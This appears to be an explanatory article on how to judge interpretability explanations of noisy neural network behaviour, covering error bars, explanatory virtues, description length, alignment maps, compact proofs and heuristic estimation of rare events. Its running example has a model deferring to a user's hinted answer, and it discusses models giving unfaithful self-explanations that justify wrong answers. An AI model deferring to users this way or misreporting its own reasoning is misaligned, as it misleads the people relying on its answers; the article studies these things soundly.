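# How to judge explanations of neural network behaviour when the behaviour is noisy

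## What is an explanation of a model's behaviour, and how is it judged?

Interpretability is the field of machine learning research that tries to explain what trained neural networks do. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically by correcting the network's errors on example data. Nobody writes down how the trained network solves a task, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Their explanation might be a list of the internal parts that produce a certain answer, a rule about which inputs lead to that answer, or a statistical model of the network's test scores. These are quantitative claims about things that fluctuate from one measurement to the next, and competent groups can study the same kind of network and reach contradictory explanations, so the field needs grounds for preferring one explanation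 to another.

### Language models and their answers

A language model is a neural network that takes text, cut into short units called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The text passes through a series of layers, each of which computes lists of numbers, called activations, from the numbers before it. A component is any part of the network that researchers can measure or alter. It can be an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another, a neuron, which computes a single number, or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted combination of many activations. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits, and a probability of one gives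 a loss of zero.

The same prompt can get different answers on different occasions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the model from the system that contains it. The model is a deterministic function, so the same text yields the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. The system turns those probabilities into text, commonly by sampling the next token from them, appending it and running the model again. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, ten runs of the prompt will produce about seven yeses. A system can instead pick the most likely token every time, which removes this source of variation. It can also add tools, hidden prompts or other models.

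Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that interpretability researchers have exact measurements and perfectly reproducible experiments, which other sciences lack. This is true of a model's probabilities on one fixed input. It is not true of a sampled answer, or of a general claim about how a model treats a certain kind of question, since researchers test only some questions of that kind.

Researchers often use two kinds of internal explanation. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, for completing a sentence with the right one of two names. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained tool that approximates a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The activations a are approximately z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where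 each d is a dictionary feature and nearly all of the z values are zero on any given input. Researchers hope that a person can attach a meaning to each feature, which is seldom possible for single neurons.

### Behaviour, explanation and error

To study a behaviour quantitatively, we define it as the mean, over a chosen set of inputs, of a function f that turns the model's output on each input into a number. The function might be 1 when the model answers "yes" and 0 otherwise, or it might be the loss, or the difference between the log-probabilities of two names. A different set of inputs defines a different behaviour. An explanation is a simpler model of the network that specifies what the behaviour depends on and predicts its value.

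In an invented example, researchers ask a model 100 yes-or-no questions, and each prompt includes the user's remark "I think the answer is yes". The model answers yes 70 times, and the researchers propose that it tends to follow the user's hint. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 0.7, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from limited sampling. We divide the variance by the number of observations and take the square root, which gives √(0.21/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Asking four times as many questions would halve the standard error.

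The hint explanation implies that removing the hint will lower the rate. Testing this requires an intervention, a deliberate change made to see what follows. The researchers take 100 new questions of the same kind, leave out the hint, and count 40 yeses. The drop is 30 points, with a standard error of about 6.7 points from both batches combined, so chance is a poor explanation. If the second batch had produced 65 yeses, the drop of 5 points would have been smaller than its standard error, and the data would have been consistent with a model that ignores hints. Researchers also intervene inside the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value, and patching replaces an activation with its value from another input.

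The same average can come from different behaviours that need different explanations. A model can have a 70% rate of saying yes because it says yes to every question with probability 0.7, or because it always says yes to 70 of 100 questions and always says no to the other 30. Both cases give the same mean and the same variance of 0.21 in a single pass, so the only way to tell them apart is to run the same questions again.

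### Why a complete record explains so little

For any network f and input x with f(x) = y, one can always give an error-free explanation of the output by writing out every operation the network performed to get from x to y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this computational trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. For a model with a billion weights, the trace contains roughly a billion multiplications per token. In the example above, the trace for question 17 would show exactly how the model computed a probability of, say, 0.83 for "yes", but it would not include the statement that the model followed the hint, or any prediction for question 18.

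The weights are enough to forecast the network's answer to question 18 perfectly, but only by running the network to produce that answer. This gives the researcher no simpler model and teaches them nothing about which features of a question matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression for this reason. In their account, an explanation uses regularities in the data so that a short description can stand in for a long one. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't help anyone understand it better.

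A language model can also give a short, readable explanation of its answer when asked, but that explanation may not be true. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, doubts their faithfulness, meaning how closely they match what the network does. Models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, asking for an explanation can change the decision, and a model that has given a wrong answer may still justify it coherently. The paper also asks that tests of faithfulness allow for nondeterminism and not treat a single run as definitive evidence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) is more lenient. It argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would make the answer make sense, and that a report of activations would not serve them.

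That is probably right about ordinary conversation, but an explanation used to predict a model's behaviour has to be about the network. A model can decide that 91 is not prime by some crude rule about final digits and then give a correct proof. That proof would be a bad guide to what the model will say about 87.

### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

The explanations that researchers publish fall between the exact but useless trace and the readable but unreliable story, and they are hard to compare. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with such a case. Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024) each explained how small networks learn the same algebraic task. Both explanations looked valid, but their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with a two-stage framework, which first sets the conditions an explanation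 must meet to count as mechanistic and then ranks the explanations that pass by their virtues.

An explanation must meet four conditions. It must be model-level, which means that it covers the network but not the sampling procedure or other parts of the system. It must be ontic, which means that it refers only to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" is a causal story that fails this condition, because the aether does not exist. An explanation must also be causal-mechanistic, giving an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. The correlation between ice cream sales and shark attacks allows decent predictions but fails this condition, because hot weather drives both. Finally, an explanation must be falsifiable, so some possible observation would count against it.

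Most explanations of test scores fail the model-level condition because, as the companion paper notes, capability tests typically measure whole systems, including prompts and tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not treat this as a flaw. Their conditions distinguish one kind of explanation from others, and a statistical model of test scores can be a good explanation of another kind.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw their explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. In the Bayesian tradition, an explanation E is better when it gives the data a higher probability. Accuracy is P(data given E). Precision is the average log-probability that E would assign to data if E were true, and it is high when E rules out many possible outcomes. In the hint example, the rule "the model always follows the hint" gives a probability of zero to a batch with 30 exceptions. The rule "it answers yes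 70% of the time when there is a hint" gives that exact sequence of answers a log-probability of about −88 bits, which is low, but the first rule's log-probability is minus infinity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi split the log of accuracy into two parts. Descriptiveness is the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual data points, and co-explanation is the extra log-probability that E gives to the points when they are taken together. Suppose that a model answers yes to ten questions in a row. One explanation is that each answer is a separate coin toss. Another is that the model picks yes or no at the start, with equal chances, and repeats it. Both give any single answer a probability of 1/2, so they have equal descriptiveness. But the coin-toss explanation gives the run of ten a probability of 1/1024, while the other gives it 1/2. The difference is 9 bits, all of it co-explanation. Precision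 splits in the same way into power and unification.

The framework takes consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, along with accuracy and scope, which overlap with the Bayesian list. Fruitfulness is the probability that E gives to data that were unavailable when someone devised E, much like performance on a held-out test set. The framework also takes the physicist David Deutsch's requirement that an explanation be hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of Demeter while her daughter Persephone stayed in the underworld, and one could swap the characters without changing any prediction. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis allows no such substitutions, and it correctly implies that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

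Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity, meaning that no small edit increases the difference. If someone amends the hint rule to "the model follows the hint, except on questions 4, 9, 23..." and lists all 30 exceptions, the rule fits the batch perfectly and gains 88 bits of log accuracy. But it takes about 85 bits to specify which 30 of the 100 questions are exceptions, and roughly another 7 to state that there are 30. The added complexity nearly cancels the gain, as it should when the exceptions follow no pattern, and the list doesn't help predict whether the model will follow the hint on a new question.

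The fourth tradition, which goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948, values explanations that appeal to general laws. For neural networks, these would be principles that hold across many models and tasks, and there are few so far. The table lists the virtues, with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's verdicts on the full computational trace.

| Virtue | Tradition | Meaning | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
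| Accuracy | Bayesian, Kuhnian | High probability for the observed data | Yes |
| Precision | Bayesian | Narrow, risky predictions | Yes |
| Prior | Bayesian | Plausibility given background theory | No |
| Descriptiveness | Bayesian | Fit to data points taken singly | Yes |
| Co-explanation | Bayesian | Extra fit to data points taken together | No |
| Power | Bayesian | Precision about single observations | Yes |
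| Unification | Bayesian, Kuhnian | Precision about how observations hang together | No |
| Consistency | Kuhnian | No internal contradiction | Yes |
| Simplicity | Kuhnian | Few entities, or a short description | No |
| Fruitfulness | Kuhnian | Success on new data | No |
| Falsifiability | Deutschian | Testable predictions | Yes |
| Hard to vary | Deutschian | No small edit does as well | No |
| Lawfulness | Nomological | Appeal to general principles | No |

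The trace also meets all four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation and has six of the thirteen virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still judge it a bad explanation, because they give simplicity, fruitfulness and hardness to vary more weight than the other virtues, and the trace has none of these three.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the same rubric to rate existing methods, with three grades per virtue. Clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and predicts the same behaviour for the whole group, is falsifiable and can be as simple as the researcher likes, since the researcher picks the number of groups, but it offers no mechanism. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and have some co-explanatory value, because one dictionary has to serve for every input. However, they are easy to vary, because some features have little effect on what the model goes on to do, which makes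 them free parameters in the explanation, and because researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear justification. Circuits do well on falsifiability and on faithfulness under intervention, but researchers usually describe one circuit for one task and give no credit to an account that reuses the same parts for a related task. Compact proofs, which grade an explanation by the performance guarantee that one can derive from it, get the highest marks.

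These ratings are informed opinion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi graded the methods themselves, including some they had worked on. Jaburi has co-written work on compact proofs, and Ayonrinde devised the sparse autoencoder variant that the paper presents as an improvement on the standard one. They concede that nobody yet knows how to use compact proofs to get informative guarantees for much larger models. They also find that, across the methods, too little attention goes to unification, general laws and simplicity in any principled sense. That finding holds up despite these caveats, because their descriptions of how people use circuits and autoencoders support it.

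### What the listener already believes

The table leaves out the person who receives the explanation. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, propose a definition that includes that person. They start from counterfactual explanations, which cite a fact that, if different, would have changed the outcome. They argue that a definition must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact the explanation could cite. They use their definition to show why the outputs of large language models are hard to explain well.

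In the hint example, many facts pass the counterfactual test. The model might have answered differently if the user had left out the remark, if the question had been in Finnish, or if the training data had contained fewer agreeable conversations. Which of these facts to cite depends on what the listener already knows. Someone who wrote the prompt and knows it contains the remark may want to hear about the training data, while someone who sees only the answers needs to hear about the remark. *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* recounts that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl similarly define explanation relative to an agent's epistemic state, which is roughly a set of causal models with a probability attached to each.

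The more formal framework also makes the quality of an explanation partly relative to the listener. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the conciseness of an explanation as its description length given a background theory B, and its prior as its probability given B. If B is what a particular listener believes, both numbers change from one listener to the next. They write in a companion paper that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and priors, and on whether the interpreter wants a guarantee of safety, a rough way to steer the model, or scientific understanding.

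Accuracy and the outcome of an intervention don't depend on the listener. For example, removing the hint lowers the rate of yeses by 30 points whatever the listener believes. A definition that ultimately relied on the listener's beliefs would reward the fluent self-explanations described above, which tend to fit what people already expect. It is more sensible to test whether an explanation is true against the network, and then let the listener decide which of the true explanations is worth giving.

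### Four criteria

There appears to be no agreed list of criteria for a good quantitative explanation of a network. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) is a position paper whose title criticises the state of the field. The four criteria below combine ideas from the traditions above and from ordinary statistical practice.

1. The explanation gives a simple mapping from data to behaviour, short enough for a person to get from an input to a prediction without running the network.
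2. It divides into parts, so that one can examine a part and its contribution without holding the rest in mind.
3. It predicts correctly what happens when someone changes the input, the activations or the weights.
4. It accounts for noise and variability. It separates the variation it explains from the variation that no explanation could remove, and it comes with an honest margin of error.

Simplicity has the broadest support. Kuhn lists it, Deutsch's standard penalises explanations that lack it, and the full trace fails as an explanation because it is not simple. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure of simplicity for networks as an open question.

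Division into parts comes from the mechanistic tradition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. The closest of the virtues is local decodability, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi put in an appendix and which means that a reader can use a segment of the explanation without consulting the whole. Researchers disagree about whether a network has one correct division. The companion paper argues that a well-trained network contains a unique underlying explanation in its own learned structures, because its success on new data would otherwise be a miracle. Williams and colleagues reply, in effect, that biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without calling any of them the true level, and that a division of a network should be judged by the understanding,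 prediction and control it makes possible. The network's success supports the claim that it has captured some real structure, but gives much weaker support to the claim that only one description of that structure is right.

Prediction under intervention draws on the causal-mechanistic condition, falsifiability and fruitfulness. Williams and colleagues call support for intervention a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, and the counterfactual half of Mahon and colleagues' definition also supports this criterion. An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs through different intermediate steps from the model's own, so the companion paper distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which is agreement in outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires agreement in the intermediate steps. Intervening on the activations can reveal a mismatch in those steps when comparing outputs on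 ordinary inputs cannot.

The account of noise has the least support in the philosophical literature, though Bayesian accuracy implies part of it, as the zero score of the "always follows the hint" rule shows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that an explanation at maximal precision would capture a lot of noise along with the signal. But none of their explanatory virtues requires a standard error or a check that a second sample of inputs would lead to the same explanation. Both requirements come from statistics, and they apply because an explanation that researchers fit to a sample is an estimate.

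The criteria can conflict. The full trace predicts the effect of any intervention, provided one recomputes it, but it is far too complex. If two attention heads can stand in for one another, ablating either may change almost nothing while ablating both changes a great deal. An explanation that lists their separate contributions is simple but wrong about the joint ablation, and adding a term for their interaction corrects the prediction but makes the explanation more complex. Allowing too much for noise can make an explanation impossible to refute, such as the claim that a hint raises the rate of yeses by somewhere between 0 and 60 points. To balance accuracy and simplicity, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend that researchers look for explanations on the Pareto frontier, where neither can be improved without worsening the other. The frontier usually contains many explanations. Someone who must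 certify a safety-critical system will choose a longer and more exact one than someone who wants to know whether to delete the user's remark from the prompt.

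## How simple should an explanation be?

The simplicity of an explanation depends on both the rule that predicts behaviour from an input, such as "the model answers yes when the user hints at yes", and the correspondence between the explanation's terms and the activations that researchers measure. If the explanation contains a variable for "the user has hinted at yes", researchers have to specify which activations hold that variable and how to calculate its value from them. Even when the rule is short, this correspondence can be complicated and may do most of the computation needed to predict the behaviour. The explanation as a whole is then less simple than its rule.

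### Bits for the rule and bits for its errors

We can compare a short, rough rule with a long, accurate one by measuring both length and error in bits. If a rule gives an outcome probability p, recording that outcome takes log₂(1/p) bits, so less probable outcomes take more bits. The description length of a set of outputs is the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the number needed to record the outputs for someone who already has the rule.

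Suppose that a model gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, half of them yes. Without a rule, each answer has a probability of 1/2 and takes 1 bit to encode, so the total is 1,000 bits. If a researcher builds rules from a list of 1,024 basic terms, each term takes 10 bits to name, and a rule with six terms takes 60 bits. If that rule is right 90% of the time, each answer it predicts correctly takes log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and each answer it gets wrong takes log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. The 1,000 answers then take 469 bits, and adding the rule brings the total to 529. With a forty-term rule that is right 95% of the time, the answers take only 286 bits, but the rule takes 400, so the total is 686.

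| Rule | Bits for the rule | Total for 1,000 outputs | Total for 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Six terms, 90% accurate | 60 | 529 | 46,960 |
| Forty terms, 95% accurate | 400 | 686 | 29,040 |

The longer rule saves about 0.18 bits per output but takes an extra 340 bits to state, so it gives a shorter total description only after about 1,860 outputs. The right complexity therefore depends on the amount of data. Here, 1,000 outputs are too few to justify the 34 extra terms, while 100,000 are far more than enough. This assumes that the longer rule stays 95% accurate. If the researcher chose the extra terms because they happened to fit the first 1,000 outputs, the rule's accuracy will fall on the next 99,000.

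Memorising the answers does not reduce description length. A list of all 1,000 yes-or-no answers makes no errors but takes 1,000 bits, the same as having no rule, and the full computational trace is far longer than the outputs it accounts for. A rule can also reduce description length by less when the answers are easier to predict. If 70% of the answers were yes, a researcher who knew only that rate could record them in about 881 bits instead of 1,000.

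The rule with the lowest total also maximises log accuracy minus complexity, with both in bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this quantity to decide whether an explanation is hard to vary. They distinguish three measures of complexity, which may rank explanations differently. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its description length, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Parsimony is the easiest to apply, but it is also the easiest to abuse because an attention head with many thousands of weights counts as one entity, the same as a single neuron.

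How concise an explanation is depends on which terms are basic in the researcher's language. "The user has hinted at yes" takes the standard 10 bits if it is a basic term, but could take thousands if the researcher must define a hint by listing the phrases that count as one. The researcher needs to define each term only once, so the choice of language matters less as the data grow. But with a few hundred test questions, a common number in practice, two sensible languages can favour different rules.

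### How much work can the correspondence do?

To test whether a network runs a certain algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They use patching, in which they translate the activations for one input, replace one variable with its value from another input, translate back, and let the network finish its computation. If the proposed algorithm is correct, the network's output should change as the algorithm's output does when the same variable is replaced.

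Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this test becomes uninformative if the map can be any function. An unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm for a task fit a network that solves the task. Their result assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations at the layer in question, and that changing those activations can produce every possible output.

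For example, suppose a network receives three bits, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One algorithm first computes u, which is 1 if a and b differ, and then compares u with c. Another first computes v, which is 1 if b and c differ, and then compares v with a. Suppose also that the layer under study contains only a copy of the three bits, so the network has not yet computed anything.

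A researcher who believes in the first algorithm can map the activations (a, b, c) to (u, c, a). For the input (1, 0, 0), this gives u = 1, c = 0 and a = 1. The researcher replaces u with 0, taken from another input, and maps back. The result is (1, 1, 0), the only activations with u = 0, c = 0 and a = 1. The network outputs 0 for these, as the first algorithm predicts. The test succeeds for every pair of inputs, and it also succeeds for the second algorithm with a map to (v, a, b). Both explanations get a perfect score at a layer where neither u nor v exists, because the map itself computes u or v and the researcher attributes the result to the network.

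The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to a direction in activation space. This works here because no weighted sum of a and b separates the cases where they differ from the cases where they match, so a linear map finds neither u nor v in the copied bits. But the restriction relies on the assumption that networks store their variables as directions. Suppose that a later layer has a neuron that holds a + b, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Then u is 1 exactly when the neuron is at 1, and the rest of the network may well use it that way. A linear map would miss u, because the neuron's value for u = 1 lies between its two values for u = 0. A map that could rise and then fall would find it. Whether the network has "computed u" at this layer therefore depends on how complex a map we allow, which the definition of a successful test doesn't specify.

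Adding the map's description length to the length of the rule would rule out maps that are huge lookup tables, which for twenty input bits would have over a million rows. The map in the example would still pass, since "compare a with b" is about as short as a function can be. We therefore also need to check whether the same kind of map would have fitted a wrong answer equally well.

Researchers who use probes have had a check of this sort for years. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can succeed by learning the property itself from the training examples, even if the network does not represent it in a convenient form. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed control tasks, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever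 the word occurs. The researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it can only do well by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

For instance, a large probe might get 96% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a linear probe gets 94% and 70%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 4 points against 24, so the linear probe's result is better evidence about the network. The same reasoning applies to alignment maps. In the three-bit example, a researcher who had tried the same class of maps on the second algorithm would have found an equally good fit, and so no grounds for preferring the first. A control can show that a map is too flexible to support a given conclusion, but it can't prove that a linear map is the right kind.

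### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

A formal proof can't hide complexity in the correspondence between an explanation and the network, because it has to include every step. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on an algorithmic task. They then wrote several proofs, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy for the network. The Alignment Research Center, which supported the work, describes the result in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* as a trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, meaning how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true one. A brute-force proof checks every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a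 very long time. A trivial proof notes only that accuracy can't be below 0%. The proofs in between use some of the network's structure to get a better bound for their length.

The network's task was to pick out the largest of several numbers. Suppose there are four numbers, each from 0 to 63. A brute-force proof has to check 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, cases. If researchers discover that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, they can check those two steps instead. Checking that the larger number in each pair gets more attention takes at most 64 × 64, or 4,096, comparisons, and the copying step takes one check for each of the 64 numbers. If the explanation were false, one of these checks would fail, so it could not be used to shorten the proof.

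The researchers must still prove that nothing else in the network overturns the result, and this step loosens the bound. Suppose that 100 small interactions between components each raise or lower the score of the right answer by 0.1, effectively at random, and that the right answer leads by 3. The interactions mostly cancel out. Their sum is typically around √100 × 0.1, or 1, and it wipes out the lead in about one case in a thousand. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all 100 interactions lower the score and subtract 10 in total, so it can't guarantee a single correct answer. To do better, it would have to work out the signs for each input, and unstructured errors like these can't be compressed into a short description. The bound gets looser as the proof leaves more of the network unanalysed, because it has to add up more worst cases.

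The Alignment Research Center concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. It points out that mathematicians often can't prove that something lacks structure even when nobody seriously doubts it, as with the apparent randomness of the digits of π. This is a strong objection to proofs as a general method but a weaker one to proofs as a standard, since for a small network a short proof with a tight bound is still about the best possible evidence of understanding.

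### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The center's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which treats the parts of a calculation as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship. For the 100 interactions above, the signs would be treated as random, giving an estimate that the network is almost always right. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the twenty square roots from √101 to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it averages 4.5 and the estimated sum is 90. If someone proves that the first digit is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5, with the other nineteen digits still estimated at 4.5 each. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

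Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong, and further arguments can overturn it, but it doesn't have to assume the worst about everything it leaves out. The Alignment Research Center produced a heuristic explanation of the network that picks the largest number, following roughly the same analysis as one of the proofs. Because the explanation approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

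Nobody has a general procedure that turns arguments into estimates like this. Christiano and colleagues propose that a good procedure should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that the next argument will raise its estimate of 90, the estimate should already be higher. One precise version of this idea requires the errors to average out over a range of problems and to be unrelated to certain simple predictors. Christiano and colleagues show that even for the average product of several normally distributed quantities, computing a linear estimate that meets this requirement is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle.

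### Counting the surprise that remains

The Alignment Research Center grades heuristic explanations using surprise accounting, which has the same two parts as description length. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, which counts the times something "worked out" for no apparent reason. The second is how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation. The total is measured in bits, and lower is better.

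The center's example is a logic circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is a surprise of 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. A first explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit, and each of the 256 outputs is now a surprise of log₂(1/0.75) bits, so the total falls to about 107.25 bits.

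The circuit has two halves, and the NOT gates in one half follow from those in the other. Stating this takes another 15 bits and raises the probability of TRUE only to about 0.78, so the total barely changes, at 107.17 bits. But wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Describing those 7 pairs takes 7 more bits and shows that one half is the exact negation of the other. Since "something or its negation" is always true, the behaviour is no longer surprising at all, and the total falls to 23 bits.

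The example also shows that an explanation can improve in jumps. The pattern of NOT gates took 15 bits to describe and saved barely more than that, so a researcher who judged it by its own contribution would have discarded it, even though the solution depends on it. Automated methods that search for explanations through small improvements could easily miss steps like this.

The bit counts depend on which circuits we consider possible. Specifying the final gate takes 1 bit because we consider only AND and OR. It would take 4 bits if we considered all sixteen possible two-input gates. The description length of a rule depends on the choice of language in the same way. This dependence is harder to ignore in a neural network, where there is no obvious list of what a component might have been.

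Unlike most measures of simplicity, surprise accounting indicates when to stop looking for a better explanation. The center compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation, in bits, that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Where a network has memorised a set of facts, there may be no better explanation than a lookup table.

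### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center's other standard is based on what an explanation lets us calculate. Researchers normally estimate a network's average behaviour by sampling: they run the network on N random inputs and average the results. The center's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that an explanation can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation. Every network should have an explanation roughly no longer than the network itself, and a procedure that uses it to estimate the average output. The procedure should take no longer than about N runs of the network, and its squared error should be no larger than that of N samples.

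Knowing the structure behind a rare event can make its probability much easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take around 10¹⁸ samples to see one case. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results. But if the conditions are not independent, for example because they share a cause, this estimate could be far too low.

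The conjecture as stated has a loophole, because an "explanation" could just state the answer. The center closes it by giving the network a second input, the context. The explanation must be fixed before anyone draws a context at random, and the procedure must then estimate the average output for that context. If there are enough possible contexts, a list of all the answers would be longer than the network. This combines a test on new data with a limit on length.

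The procedure must also be "mechanistic", which the center doesn't formally define. Roughly, it must deduce the average from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network gives 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. A sampling estimate of the average is 1. A mechanistic estimate that starts from 0, with no structural reason to revise it, counts the hundred known cases and leaves all the others at 0. This is absurd for everyday purposes such as the hint example in the previous section, where a hundred questions gave a usable estimate of the rate of yeses for very little effort. The rule makes more sense if the worry is that training has produced a network that looks good on exactly the inputs people test.

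*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) whose weights are random, as they are before training. An MLP is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a simple function to the results. The method passes a summary of all possible inputs from layer to layer instead of running individual inputs through the network. The summary begins with the mean of each activation and the covariances between activations. Adding higher-order terms, which describe how far the activations depart from a normal distribution, makes the summary more accurate but requires more computation. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict error target, the method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion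 to the network's width.

They tested it on networks with 256 neurons per layer, comparing its estimates with an average over about 17 billion samples, which they treated as the truth. At equal computation, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, these versions fell behind sampling once they included fourth-order terms. The method did especially well on rare events in networks with four layers. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. For events that rare, sampling with the same computation does worse than guessing zero.

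These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it for the hardware. The center has since started a public contest, also using random networks, to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

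### Networks that have learned something

A random network is the easiest case for this approach because the presumption that nothing is related to anything else is close to true by construction. Training creates relationships, and according to the Alignment Research Center, specific higher-order terms can then become much more important. The method would need "advice" on which of these terms to track. Most people would call that advice the explanation, and nobody yet has a general way to produce it.

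*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center in January 2026, collects small trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The version for two numbers has 10 parameters and makes an error about once in 13,000 cases. Its output has a few linear pieces, and researchers could check them one by one. They needed 14 bits to record the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 bits for which of two coefficients was larger in four of the pieces, and about 22 bits for the surprising fact that the coefficients nearly matched in the other two. The total of about 40 bits plausibly equals the amount of optimisation in the network, so they consider it fully understood. They estimated the error rate with a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

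The next network has 32 parameters. The researchers roughly matched sampling on it and think they more or less understand it. The one after that has 432 parameters and processes sequences of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers identified what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, up to the second-to-last, and others track the maximum with one number left out. This was enough to build a network by hand that solves the task with 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that nobody has disentangled, and the approximation errors add up. The researchers could not use what they knew to produce a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy, and they say that matching sampling on it would be a major breakthrough.

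Many interpretability papers would present those five neurons as a successful explanation, and in some sense they are one. The descriptions are short and readable, and they guided the design of a working network. The comparison with sampling shows how much they leave out, but it is a harsh test because sampling works very well here. A few thousand runs of a tiny network take very little compute, and they are enough to estimate how often it succeeds when the rate is around 95%.

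Rare behaviours are a fairer target, but the evidence from transformers is mixed. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents work on models with one to four layers, in which estimates extrapolated from the network's activations beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling. Importance sampling runs the network mostly on inputs that make the rare event more likely, then corrects the average for that choice. It finds these inputs using the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Any claim that an explanation is useful should be tested against importance sampling as well, since it needs no explanation and can do better than plain sampling.

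### Short programs that take too long to run

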